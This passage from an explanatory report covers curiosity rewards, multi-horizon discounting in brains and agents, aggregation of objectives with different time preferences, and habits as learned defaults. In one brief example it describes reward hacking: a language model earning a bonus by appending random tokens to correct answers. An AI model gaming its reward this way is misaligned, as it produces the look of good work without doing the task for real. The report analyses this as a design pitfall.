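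### Combining rewards with different weaknesses

A designer might combine several measures if each fails in its own way. Belikov's paper, a research agenda from September 2026, explores this idea and proposes experiments but reports no results. One of the rewards it covers is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Empowerment equals the variety of possible next situations minus the variety that remains once the action is known.

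The random screen doesn't attract an agent that seeks empowerment. Eight images are possible before the agent presses the button, or 3 bits, and the same eight are possible afterwards, so its empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0. The agent is drawn to a dial with eight settings, because it always gets the setting it chooses. Each turn of the dial therefore offers 3 − 0 = 3 bits. Belikov predicts that such an agent could get stuck flipping a switch, and compares this to people who can't stop playing a computer game.

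| Reward | Random screen with eight images | Dial with eight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, after learning | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Information gain about the odds | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Adding surprise to empowerment would not help here. The sum is 3 bits at both the screen and the dial, so the agent could get stuck at either. Combining two rewards offsets their weaknesses only if one pushes the agent away from the situation where the other fails.

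One of Belikov's examples meets this condition. An agent is rewarded for developing "skills" that an observer can tell apart by where they take it. In a round arena, it can earn this reward by giving each skill a narrow wedge and never leaving the centre. A novelty bonus for positions far from those it has already visited would drive it outwards, and the wedges would become useful directions of travel.

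Another example is an agent that changes the pixels of an image. Empowerment alone would encourage it to produce something like static, because it can control every pixel separately. A second reward, for images in which one part helps to predict another, rules out static but permits the same checkerboard every time. A third, for variety between images, rules out repeating the checkerboard. Belikov acknowledges that an endless series of barcodes might still satisfy all three.

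Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's information rewards will solve the problem, and proposes changing its environment instead. In the planned environment, every action uses energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become weaker and less precise, so it loses control over the dial and its empowerment falls. This would give it a reason to look for food even if eating earned no reward. Belikov wants to add toys and noisy televisions to this environment and measure how long agents spend on them, with and without these energy effects. The proposal resembles Moreno-Bote and colleagues' account of thirst, in which an animal drinks to keep its options open. An alternative would be to add homeostatic reward directly, so that growing hunger eventually outweighs the screen's attraction.

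### Choosing a measure

How long an agent will run determines whether the choice of curiosity measure matters more than the decision to add curiosity at all. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' simulations without money, any of three measures was much better than none for reaching the goal the first time. Agents that clicked at random needed a median of 236 actions, compared with 74 for agents that sought surprise, 68 for novelty and 57 for information gain.

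All three kinds of agent did similarly well in the first round, so a designer who tested them only once would have missed the difference that appeared later. By the fifth round, more than half of the surprise-seeking agents failed to leave the random region within 3,000 actions, while the agents that sought information gain spent less and less time there. The researchers had tuned all the agents for speed in the first round and given them perfect memories, so the exact figures would differ in other settings.

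The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose an engineer trains one to solve mathematics problems and adds a bonus for answers that a second model predicts poorly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), a string of random tokens earns about 15.6 bits per token. A sensible proof would earn far less, because much of it can be predicted from the preceding text. Giving the bonus only to correct solutions would remove the reward for pure gibberish, but the model could still earn the bonus by adding random text to a correct answer.

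Information gain avoids this trap in principle, but it is harder to compute. A learner that sees only 61 images can calculate it by counting, but an agent with a camera has to approximate it. One option is to train several predictive models on the same experience and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. Once all the models have learned the odds of the random screen, they make the same prediction and the reward disappears, even though none of them can tell which image will come next.

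A designer who wants human-like curiosity has a different problem. If novelty drives people's exploration, an accurate copy will also be attracted to random images. The attraction may cause more trouble in the copy than in people. People's later searches had a median length of less than 100 actions, and outside the laboratory they get hungry and tired and have other things to do. An agent with only the novelty reward has no such reasons to stop.

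## Learning with several time horizons at once

A designer who gives a curious agent a second reward, for food or fuel, has to decide how far ahead the agent should look for each. Animals seem to use more than one discount factor even for a single kind of reward, though using one for everything is the simplest choice.

A learner that applies several discount factors to one reward still has only one reward. Suppose soup worth 10 is three steps away. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 7.3 and a learner with a factor of 0.5 values it at 1.25, but both are predicting the same reward. If one of them cared about soup and the other about finishing a chapter, they would have different rewards even if their discount factors were identical. So finding many horizons in the brain would not show that the brain has many rewards.

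### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, analysed recordings from eight mice trained with four odours, each of which predicted water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds). The mice began licking later when the delay was longer, so they had learned roughly when to expect the water.

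A mouse can't predict which odour will come next, so a dopamine neuron's response to the odour should reflect the discounted value of the water. On average, the 50 neurons in the analysis responded less to odours that predicted a longer wait. But some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away keeps about 2% of its value for a neuron one standard deviation below the average, and about 38% for a neuron one standard deviation above it.

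Using several discount factors could help an animal tell when a reward will come. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 9 after one step and a reward of 10 after two steps both have a value of 8.1. A second prediction, with a factor of 0.5, distinguishes them by giving 4.5 for the first reward and 2.5 for the second. The ratio between the two predictions depends only on the delay, and once the delay is known, either prediction gives the reward's size.

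Masset and colleagues used a more general version of this calculation to estimate the delay from the neurons' responses. They estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials and tested the method on the other half. It recovered the delays fairly well, but failed when they shuffled the neurons' identities. It was more accurate than a model with a single discount factor at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds. The responses therefore contain information about timing, although the analysis doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses it.

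The second task was a virtual corridor that moved past the mouse at a steady speed and ended in water. Activity rose during the approach in 53 of 90 neurons and fell in 32. A difference in discount factors could explain both patterns. If value rises from 10 to 12.5 over one second, with no reward yet, the prediction error is 0.9 × 12.5 − 10 = 1.25 for a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9, but 0.5 × 12.5 − 10 = −3.75 for one with a factor of 0.5.

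This explanation assumes all the neurons use the same value, whereas the method for recovering delays works best if each neuron contributes to a separate value. Masset and colleagues also fitted the corridor data with separate values and got similar results. They suggest the brain may do something in between, so the recordings don't show how independent the horizons are.

The researchers recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. Neurons with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other, with a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that a neuron's horizon is partly a lasting property of the cell, though the task and measurement error could also explain much of the variation. The researchers found no link in either task between a neuron's discount factor and how the mouse licked before the reward. Without such a link or an experiment that changes the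 discount factors, it is unknown whether or how the differences between neurons affect the animal's choices.

### Short and long horizons across the striatum

Horizons also vary with where in the brain dopamine arrives. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, 2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum. In one experiment, five rats learned that different tones predicted a sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the core of the nucleus accumbens, the response to the 0.6-second tone was almost as large as the response to an unexpected pellet. In the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, it was much smaller. The estimated horizon was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, intermediate in the dorsomedial striatum and longest in the nucleus accumbens.

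The researchers found the same order when they measured how far back in time rewards still affected the signals. Rats poked their noses into a port for pellets while the chance of success changed without warning. The dopamine response to a pellet was smaller after a run of successes, when a pellet should be less surprising. The length of history that best predicted this effect was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the nucleus accumbens.

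Long horizons make some things harder to learn. In another experiment, Mohebi and colleagues played a tone that never preceded a pellet. After 15 days of training, it still increased dopamine in the nucleus accumbens but caused a dip in the dorsomedial striatum. They reproduced this difference in a neural network with horizons of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. Trials came roughly every 25 seconds, so 1,000 seconds covers about 40 of them. Many pellets arrive in that time whatever the current tone means, which makes it hard to learn that this tone predicts nothing.

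Some brain-imaging studies have instead suggested that the region containing the nucleus accumbens discounts especially quickly. Mohebi and colleagues argue that their result fits many studies in which this region helps animals wait and work for delayed rewards. The three places they measured also differ in other ways, such as how quickly cells remove dopamine, so time horizon may not be the only cause of the differences.

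In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that could set the discount factor. They used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice that had not learned any task. Dopamine release rose when the activation began, then fell below its usual level while the activation stayed constant. One would expect this pattern if the activated neurons signal value. If value stays at $V$ and no reward comes, the prediction error is $\gamma V - V$, which is negative whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. The balance between the initial rise and the later fall would then determine the discount factor.

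Campbell and colleagues use this balance to estimate a discount factor of 0.53 per second. That is close to Masset and colleagues' average, though both studies come partly from the same laboratory. Campbell and colleagues cite another mouse study that found about 0.9. A reward five seconds away keeps 4% of its value at 0.53 per second, but 59% at 0.9.

### From seconds to years

None of these estimates could directly support a human plan. With a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward one minute away is worth almost nothing. For a reward a year away to keep half its value, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99999998 per second. Nobody has measured a discount factor that high in a dopamine neuron, and a rodent experiment with delays of up to 12 seconds could not detect one.

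People may handle long delays by discounting over longer steps. Mohebi and colleagues point out that if the brain discounts once for each change of situation, rather than once per second, a region whose activity changes slowly will have a longer horizon. A student might likewise think of her degree as 12 terms. With a discount factor of 0.9 per term, graduation would be worth 28% of its full value to her at the start. The rodent experiments don't test this possibility. They are good evidence that one brain can hold several horizons for the same reward, but they don't show how a person weighs a pension against a holiday.

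*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large literature in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons all discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A single discount factor can't produce this pattern, but a mixture of them can. The similarity doesn't show that people and pigeons use the same mechanism. Mohebi and colleagues also leave open whether short-horizon dopamine signals make people more impatient as a reward gets closer.

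### How a mixture of horizons reverses a preference

Imagine a learner that holds one prediction for every discount factor between 0 and 1 and gives them all equal weight. The worth it assigns to a reward $t$ steps away is the average of $\gamma^t$:

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\,d\gamma = \left[\frac{\gamma^{t+1}}{t+1}\right]_0^1 = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

This is the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. A reward keeps half its value after one step of delay, a quarter after three and a tenth after nine. The first step cuts its value by 50%, but the step from nine to ten cuts it by only 9%.

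Suppose the learner can choose between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 18 after three. The table compares its choice with those of two learners that each use a single discount factor, first with these delays and then with ten steps added to both.

| Discounting | 10 after 1 step | 18 after 3 steps | 10 after 11 steps | 18 after 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | **5** | 4.5 | 0.83 | **1.29** |
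| Single factor of 0.9 | 9 | **13.1** | 3.1 | **4.6** |
| Single factor of 0.5 | **5** | 2.25 | **0.0049** | 0.0022 |

Bold marks the preferred reward in each pair. Only the learner with a mixture of discount factors changes its preference when both rewards are delayed by ten more steps. For a learner with one discount factor, the extra delay multiplies both values by $\gamma^{10}$, which can't change their order. In the mixture, the delay almost eliminates the contribution of the low discount factors, and the high ones give more value to waiting for 18. If the learner with the mixture plans to wait for 18 and then faces the choice again ten steps later, it will take 10 instead.

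In a familiar example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million from a stranger today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait 366 days for $1.1 million rather than 365 days for $1 million.

Such preferences can be reasonable. Fedus and colleagues build on work by Peter Sozou, who interpreted discounting as the risk of not surviving to collect a reward. If the risk per step is constant and known, the chance of survival falls exponentially, but if it is constant and unknown, the average chance can fall hyperbolically. Anyone who has survived for a long time is probably in a safe place, where waiting one more step adds little danger.

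But this argument justifies only the original plan. Surviving ten steps is evidence that the risk is low. If the learner updates on that evidence, its chance of surviving another $t$ steps is $11/(11+t)$ rather than $1/(1+t)$. The reward of 10 is then worth 9.2 and the reward of 18 is worth 14.1, so the learner should keep waiting. It would switch to the smaller reward only if it ignored the evidence and applied the original curve again.

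The mouse recordings fit the idea that hyperbolic choices come from a mixture of exponential curves. Masset and colleagues found that an exponential curve described single neurons better than a hyperbolic one. An earlier study found the reverse, but they suspect this was because it used responses to unexpected rewards as the point of zero delay, and such responses tend to be large for other reasons. Mohebi and colleagues used unexpected pellets in a similar way, so the same concern may apply to their estimated horizons. The order of those horizons is less affected, because exponential and hyperbolic fits gave the same order.

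### Agents that learn over several horizons

Fedus and colleagues built this mixture into an artificial agent. The agent learned a separate value for each of several discount factors using the usual update, then combined these values in a weighted sum that approximates hyperbolic discounting.

The first test gave the agent a choice between paths. The second path was 4 steps long and led to a reward of 2, the third was 9 steps long and led to a reward of 3, and so on. The risk of dying per step was hidden and varied between attempts. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. One of those agents still chose the right path, but it misjudged the value of the other paths.

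The test favoured the hyperbolic agent, because the researchers drew the risks from the distribution that makes hyperbolic discounting correct. When they drew the risks evenly from a range with the same average, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 of the best single discount factor.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, and it improved the results in 14 of 19 Atari games. To find out why, they trained another version that learned all the values but used one discount factor to choose its actions. It did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning to predict over many horizons rather than from acting on a hyperbolic mixture. One likely reason is that the extra predictions made the shared part of the network learn more about the game.

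The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only three runs per game. The improvement also depended on the rest of the agent. In a separate test on ten games, the extra predictions worked poorly with a technique that replays surprising experiences more often. That technique normally helps, but here it lowered performance in four of the games.

The best horizon depends on the task, and looking further ahead isn't always an improvement. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a reward of 10 now and a path that brings 50 at the next step and a loss of 50 at the step after. The path is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. With a discount factor of 0.1, it is worth 4.5 because the agent discounts the gain heavily, so the agent takes the 10. With 0.5, the path is worth 12.5, so the agent chooses it. With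 0.9, the path is worth 4.5 again because the agent gives the loss almost as much weight as the gain, so it takes the 10.

Samiei and colleagues used three small grid worlds to test an agent that adjusts its own mixture of time horizons. They describe a discount factor $\gamma$ by its effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 steps for a factor of 0.5 and about 32 for 0.969.

| Task | Main rewards | Best horizons for agents with one discount factor |
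|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40, with small penalties for touching lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | A prize worth 36 that disappears after a time, and eight items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps |

The agent learned ten values, each with its own discount factor, while a small network learned how much weight to give each value in each situation. Samiei and colleagues switched the task every 4,000 attempts. In all ten runs, the agent ended up with 36 to 40 of the 40 available points, about as many as the best agents with a single discount factor. In the third task it always learned to get the large prize but often missed some of the small items, and in five runs it gave most weight to discount factors that worked poorly on their own.

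At each change of task, the researchers made the agent explore at random again and gave it a learning rate they had chosen for the new task, so it did not have to notice the change itself. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a useful mixture without someone choosing its discount factor, though it still needed this other help. Samiei and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others that adapt the discount factor, or tried it in worlds too large for a table of values.

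They also trained the combined value to predict total reward without discounting, so the agent uses its many horizons to learn about a single objective. In principle, this avoids the reversal in the table above, because the final target doesn't change with the delay.

### Different rewards with different discount factors

In other agents, each reward has its own discount factor. Fedus and colleagues mention work that used one discount factor for curiosity and another for the score in difficult exploration games. A designer might do this because novelty may matter mainly in the near future, while a high score can take thousands of steps to build up.

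Suppose a student values an evening with friends at 10, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and an evening's progress on an essay at 6, with a factor of 0.9. Today, she plans what to do tomorrow. Seeing friends is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and working on the essay is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she plans to write. When tomorrow comes, neither reward is delayed, so seeing friends is worth 10 and the essay is worth 6, and she goes out. Her tastes and information haven't changed, and her plans would be consistent if she cared about only one of the two rewards.

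*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which this happens every day. An agent can work or play at each step. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
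| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. When tomorrow comes, the agent makes the same calculation and plays again. It always intends to start working the next day, but it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of these plans.

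The rodent experiments don't show whether brains have this problem, because each used only one kind of reward, water for the mice and sugar pellets for the rats. To find out, researchers could compare discount factors for two kinds of reward in the same neurons.

### Why one ordinary reward can't replace them

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current situation and action, not on what the agent did before. Pitis proves that a single function of this kind cannot, in general, capture both work and play and avoid the inconsistency.

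The proof starts from conditions that most people would want a merged objective to meet. The agent's preferences between gambles must be consistent enough that we can describe them by average value. Its preferences today about tomorrow's choices must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If every separate objective is indifferent between two options, the merged objective must be indifferent too. The merging method must work for any valid set of objectives, including conflicting ones, and must give every objective some influence.

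John Harsanyi, an economist, showed that under the conditions on gambles and indifference, the merged value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, apart from a constant. The weights must also be the same in every situation. Suppose the agent compares two plans that begin with the same action. Let $d_A$ be the difference between the plans in tomorrow's value for A, and $d_B$ the difference for B. Today's difference in merged value is then

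$$w_A\gamma_A d_A + w_B\gamma_B d_B$$

But if the merged objective is an ordinary one, it has its own discount factor, $\gamma_M$, and the same difference must equal

$$\gamma_M\,(w_A d_A + w_B d_B)$$

The two expressions must agree for every pair of plans. If two plans differ only in A, $d_B$ is zero, so $\gamma_M$ must equal $\gamma_A$. If they differ only in B, $\gamma_M$ must equal $\gamma_B$. In the student's case, the merged discount factor would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

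There is no conflict if the discount factors are equal. The three-part objective at the start of this report uses the same γ for bodily reward, information reward and the penalty for leaving a default, so the theorem does not apply to it. If bodily reward had a shorter horizon than information reward, their sum would no longer be an ordinary objective. The theorem also applies to a mixture of horizons for one reward if the agent acts on the mixture, since each horizon then counts as a separate objective. It does not apply to agents that learn from several horizons but act on only one.

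A designer could also give up one of the conditions. Pitis notes that theorists have long debated two of them: the requirement that today's and tomorrow's preferences match, and part of the condition on gambles. People often violate the first, and a model of human behaviour may need to violate it too. An artificial agent that violates it may abandon its own plans or spend effort preventing its later self from doing so. A designer could instead treat one discount factor as correct for everything, but this overrides the time preferences of the objectives, or of the people they represent. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple, who may not be equally patient.

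### Adding memory

Pitis's own solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of every objective by that objective's discount factor:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,\gamma_i}{\gamma_M}$$

The student's weights for A and B both start at 1. If $\gamma_M$ is 1, they fall to 0.5 and 0.9 the next day. Going out is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and writing 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the same as when she made her plan, so she writes. The procrastinating agent likewise plays once and then works.

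The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. If we count these numbers as part of its situation, the reward becomes ordinary again. Treating hunger as an input made it compatible with a fixed reward rule in the same way. Pitis leaves open how to choose $\gamma_M$. The choice doesn't affect the ratio of the weights, but it does affect how the agent compares outcomes that follow different histories.

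Memory makes the agent consistent by holding it to the preferences it had at the start. In the student's example, A's weight relative to B's falls to 56% after one step, 5% after five and 0.3% after ten. If A stood for eating, she would soon eat only when it helped with the essay. This decline may be acceptable for a robot with one short task, but it is a poor model of appetite, which returns every day at full strength.

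Pitis acknowledges the problem and suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent combines its remembered weights with a small share of fresh ones, so that old commitments gradually fade. He tested it on a version of the work and play example in which the agent's taste changes over the first ten steps, from playing constantly to playing every tenth step. An agent with no memory played for five steps before settling into the new pattern. An agent with full memory played once and then worked forever, ignoring its new taste. With 90% remembered and 10% fresh weights, the agent played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. Measured by the agent's initial preferences, this behavior scored 3.105, compared with 3.200 for full memory and 2.635 for no memory.

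The compromise gives up a little consistency, and someone still has to choose how quickly commitments weaken. A designer could avoid some of these choices by training the agent over one short horizon and having a judge consider the long-term consequences of its actions before approving or rejecting them. The judge would then have to weigh the horizons.

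## Habits, defaults and other learned priors

Historical discounting lets an agent's earlier priorities influence its current choices, but people's pasts also influence their choices in other ways. The student who has lentil soup every day may choose it just because she has chosen it so often. She may also think better of it than of curry because she grew up in a family that considered soup a proper lunch. According to one theory of the brain, wanting soup is a kind of belief that she will be eating it, and she acts to make that belief true.

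These could all count as learned priors, but they are separate claims. Repetition could bias what she does without changing how much she likes anything. Her upbringing could change what she likes even if she had never bought lunch before. The claim that wanting is a kind of expectation is mostly about how to write preferences down, which makes it harder to test.

### A daily snack that changed people's tastes

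Tastes can shift within weeks. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues randomly assigned healthy-weight adults to one of two yoghurts and gave them a pot twice a day for eight weeks, on top of their normal diet. Of the 49 who finished the trial, 26 had a yoghurt high in fat and sugar. The other 23 had one with about the same number of calories (roughly 80 a pot), but less fat and sugar and much more protein.

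Before and after the eight weeks, participants tasted puddings with four levels of fat and rated how much they wanted and liked each one. Compared with the other group, people who ate the rich yoghurt came to want the fat-free pudding less (t = −3.85, p = 0.0004). This is a large difference, about 1.1 standard deviations if treated as a simple comparison of two groups. Their liking for the fat-free pudding also fell, by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other group. But they also wanted the fattiest pudding less, so the yoghurt did not simply give them a taste for fat. The yoghurt did not measurably change how fatty the puddings seemed to them.

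The statistical evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The overall test of whether the yoghurt's effect on wanting depended on the pudding's fat content gave an F of 2.56. The reported p-value is 0.039, but with these sample sizes that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The same test for liking was not significant (p = 0.31), but the researchers still compared ratings of the fat-free pudding because animal studies had led them to expect a change.

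Body mass index rose slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so weight gain is unlikely to explain the results. In fMRI scans, the rich-yoghurt group also showed a larger increase in the midbrain's response to a signal that a milkshake was coming, and in the insula's response to the milkshake itself. In another task, unrelated to food, participants heard a tone and guessed whether a picture of a face or a house would follow. The odds kept changing, and correct guesses earned nothing. After eight weeks of rich yoghurt, activity in the ventral striatum and several other regions followed the errors in these guesses more closely.

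The trial is reasonable evidence that repeated exposure changes how people evaluate food, but it doesn't show a habit. Participants ate yoghurt and then rated pudding, so they weren't repeating a practised action. The cause may be partly physical, since the researchers suspect that the gut's signals to the brain about fat had weakened. The trial also included only people who already liked the yoghurt and the milkshake. The final tests were at the end of the eight weeks, so the trial doesn't show how long the changes last once people stop eating the snack.

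### Habits that outlast their reward

Psychologists usually test for a habit by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat as much of that food as it wants, or makes it ill after eating, and gives it the lever again. In many experiments, rats with a little training press less while rats with a lot of training keep pressing, although some recent animal studies conflict with this.

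The same result has been surprisingly hard to get in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. Tricomi and colleagues had earlier found habits in people after extensive training, but *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that three research groups were unable to replicate the finding. That study moved the training into a game on participants' phones, and there longer training did make people less sensitive to a loss of value in the outcome. But the most engaged players, who had the most practice and earned the most rewards, were more likely to adjust when the outcome lost its value, so the amount of practice can't be all that matters.

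One likely reason for the failures is that people notice the test. A participant who learns that a prize is now worthless can decide to stop. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from one experiment and about 30% from the next. They have not yet checked whether the task agrees with other measures of habit.

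Habits in daily life may form faster than people tend to assume. *Putting habit into practice, and practice into habit* evaluates a programme that helped people to eat and drink more healthily. Habit strength grew fastest in the first two weeks, then held steady or rose further. The gains were larger for drinks than for snacks or for fruit and vegetables. These behaviours were simple, and complicated ones may take longer. Two weeks is longer than a meal but shorter than the eight weeks over which the yoghurt changed people's tastes.

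### Repetition without reward

There are two common explanations for why a rat keeps pressing the lever. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the reinforcement learning explanation, in which the animal acts on an outdated learned value. In 2019, Miller and colleagues proposed an account of habits without values, in which an action becomes stronger each time the animal performs it, regardless of the outcome.

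A simple version of their idea needs only one line. Let $h(a)$ be the habit strength of action $a$. After each choice,

$$h(a) \leftarrow h(a) + \alpha\,[c(a) - h(a)]$$

where $c(a)$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Reward does not appear anywhere. If soup and curry both start at 0.5 and α is 0.01, the student has to choose soup about 160 times in a row before its strength reaches 0.9. She would then have to choose curry 59 times in a row to bring the two back to about even.

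*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested this account with 220 people, most of them students, in the laboratory over five days. In one task, the researchers varied how many points an option was worth and, separately, how often participants chose it during training. In the final test, a one-standard-deviation increase in an option's advantage in points multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 9.6, while a one-standard-deviation increase in how often people had chosen it before multiplied the odds by 1.25. In a second task, participants earned nothing and followed instructions about which option to pick. When they could choose freely, past repetition still multiplied the odds by 1.15, though this result only just reached significance (p = 0.039).

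Repetition did not detectably change how people rated the options afterwards in either task. This fits a bias that affects action without changing value, whereas the yoghurt changed people's ratings of food they hadn't been practising with. The bias was small, however, and some of the evidence for it is hard to rely on because it depends on the choice of model. In Nebe and colleagues' preregistered comparison, a model with reward learning alone did best for the group. It had strong or very strong support in 159 of 213 people, while a model that also included repetition had such support in 18. An unplanned analysis then constrained the combined model, and this version beat reward learning alone in 211 people.

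Nebe and colleagues also gave people six habit tasks and found that how habitual someone seemed in one task barely predicted how habitual they seemed in another. Researchers may be measuring several things under one name, in which case a designer has no single human "habit strength" to copy.

Evidence from rats also counts against the idea that habits work without values. *Hierarchical Action Control* discusses an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions, each with its own outcome. When one outcome lost its value, the rats performed the sequence that led to it less often, even though the single actions in it looked habitual. An action that seems to be a blind habit may therefore be one step in a plan that still depends on value. The student may reach for a bowl without thinking, but she went to the canteen because she was hungry.

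### The mathematics of a default

The three-part formula at the start of this report included a penalty for leaving a default. For a single choice, that penalty leads to an exact rule. Let $v(a)$ be the value of action $a$, and let $\pi_0(a)$ be its default probability. The learner picks the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

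The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's policy and its default. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ must equal the same constant, $c$, at the maximum:

$$v(a) - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \lambda = c$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{v(b)/\lambda}}$$

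So the probability of choosing an action is proportional to its default probability times $e^{v/\lambda}$. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses this rule to model choice in the brain. Engineers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models.

Suppose the student's default is to take soup with probability 0.9 and curry with probability 0.1, and today the curry is worth 2 more than the soup. Only the difference matters, so we can set the soup's value to 0. If λ is 1, soup gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and curry gets 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739, so she takes soup with probability 0.9/1.639, or about 0.55. The table shows how her choice depends on the penalty weight.

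| Penalty weight λ | Probability of soup | Probability of curry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

Her highest possible score, value minus penalty, is $\lambda \ln \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}$, which is 0.49 when λ is 1. She would score 0.2 if she kept to her default. She would score −0.30 if she always took the curry, because the penalty for abandoning the soup altogether is larger than the gain.

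We can also express the default in units of value. Default odds of 9 to 1 give the soup a head start of $\lambda \ln 9$, or about 2.2 when $\lambda$ is 1. In the earlier example the curry was worth 8 and the soup 7. That difference of 1 is smaller than the head start, so the rule predicts she takes soup about 77% of the time.

The rule helps explain why some habits survive a loss of value and others don't. A cue that predicts a certain food makes an animal more likely to perform the action that earns it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments on this effect. The effect survived weak or incomplete devaluation, such as eating one's fill, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. In the example, if the student is full and both dishes are worth 0, her choice depends only on the default, and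 she takes soup 90% of the time. If the soup has gone off and is worth −5, she takes it only about 6% of the time. A habit that ignored value completely would lead her to take the soup in both cases.

### Why a planner might need a default

Piray and Daw argue that defaults exist because they make planning easier. In a maze, the best turn at the first junction depends on the best turn at the second, and there are soon too many routes to compare. If departing from the default carries a penalty, the learner can find the value of every junction by solving a set of linear equations. It can also store a map of how easily its default behaviour leads from each place to every other, and reuse it when the goal moves.

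In simulations with seven choices in a row and random penalties along the way, this method found routes with total penalties almost as low as those of the best routes, even with a default that treated all actions equally. Piray and Daw then let the default learn from the agent's own choices, using a rule like the one for habit strength above. They trained an agent 1,000 times to find a goal in one room of a four-room maze. The learned default helped when they moved the goal elsewhere in that room, but when they moved it to another room, the agent tended to enter the old room first and did worse than an agent with no learned default.

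The method assumes that the agent controls where each action leads. In one test case, an option led to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal chance. The model wrongly preferred it to a better option, because it planned as if it could choose the gain. If an action's default probability is zero, it also stays at zero however valuable the action becomes, so a designer has to give every useful action a nonzero default probability.

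The simulations reproduce many known patterns in human and animal behaviour, but they don't show that the brain performs this calculation. Piray and Daw acknowledge that simpler learners with the same penalty would show the same habits without planning. They also leave λ as a free parameter, though they suggest it should depend on how reliable the default has been.

### Learning what to value

People also have strong preferences about things they have never done. Someone who has never worked in a bank may be sure she would hate it. Such preferences could come from how people's concepts are organised. People learn from listening and reading which things go together. If the brain predicts reward from these concepts, anything close to a well-liked concept will take on some of its value.

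Suppose the student represents each dish by two numbers and predicts that its reward will be 7 times the first number. Soup is at (1, 0), so she expects a reward of 7 from it. Curry, which she has never tried in this version, is at (0, 1), so she expects 0. Over the next term, her friends keep mentioning curry and soup together as cheap, warming lunches, and her concept of curry moves to (0.6, 0.8). She now expects 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 from it, although she hasn't eaten any curry or practised ordering it, and the rule that turns her concepts into expected reward hasn't changed.

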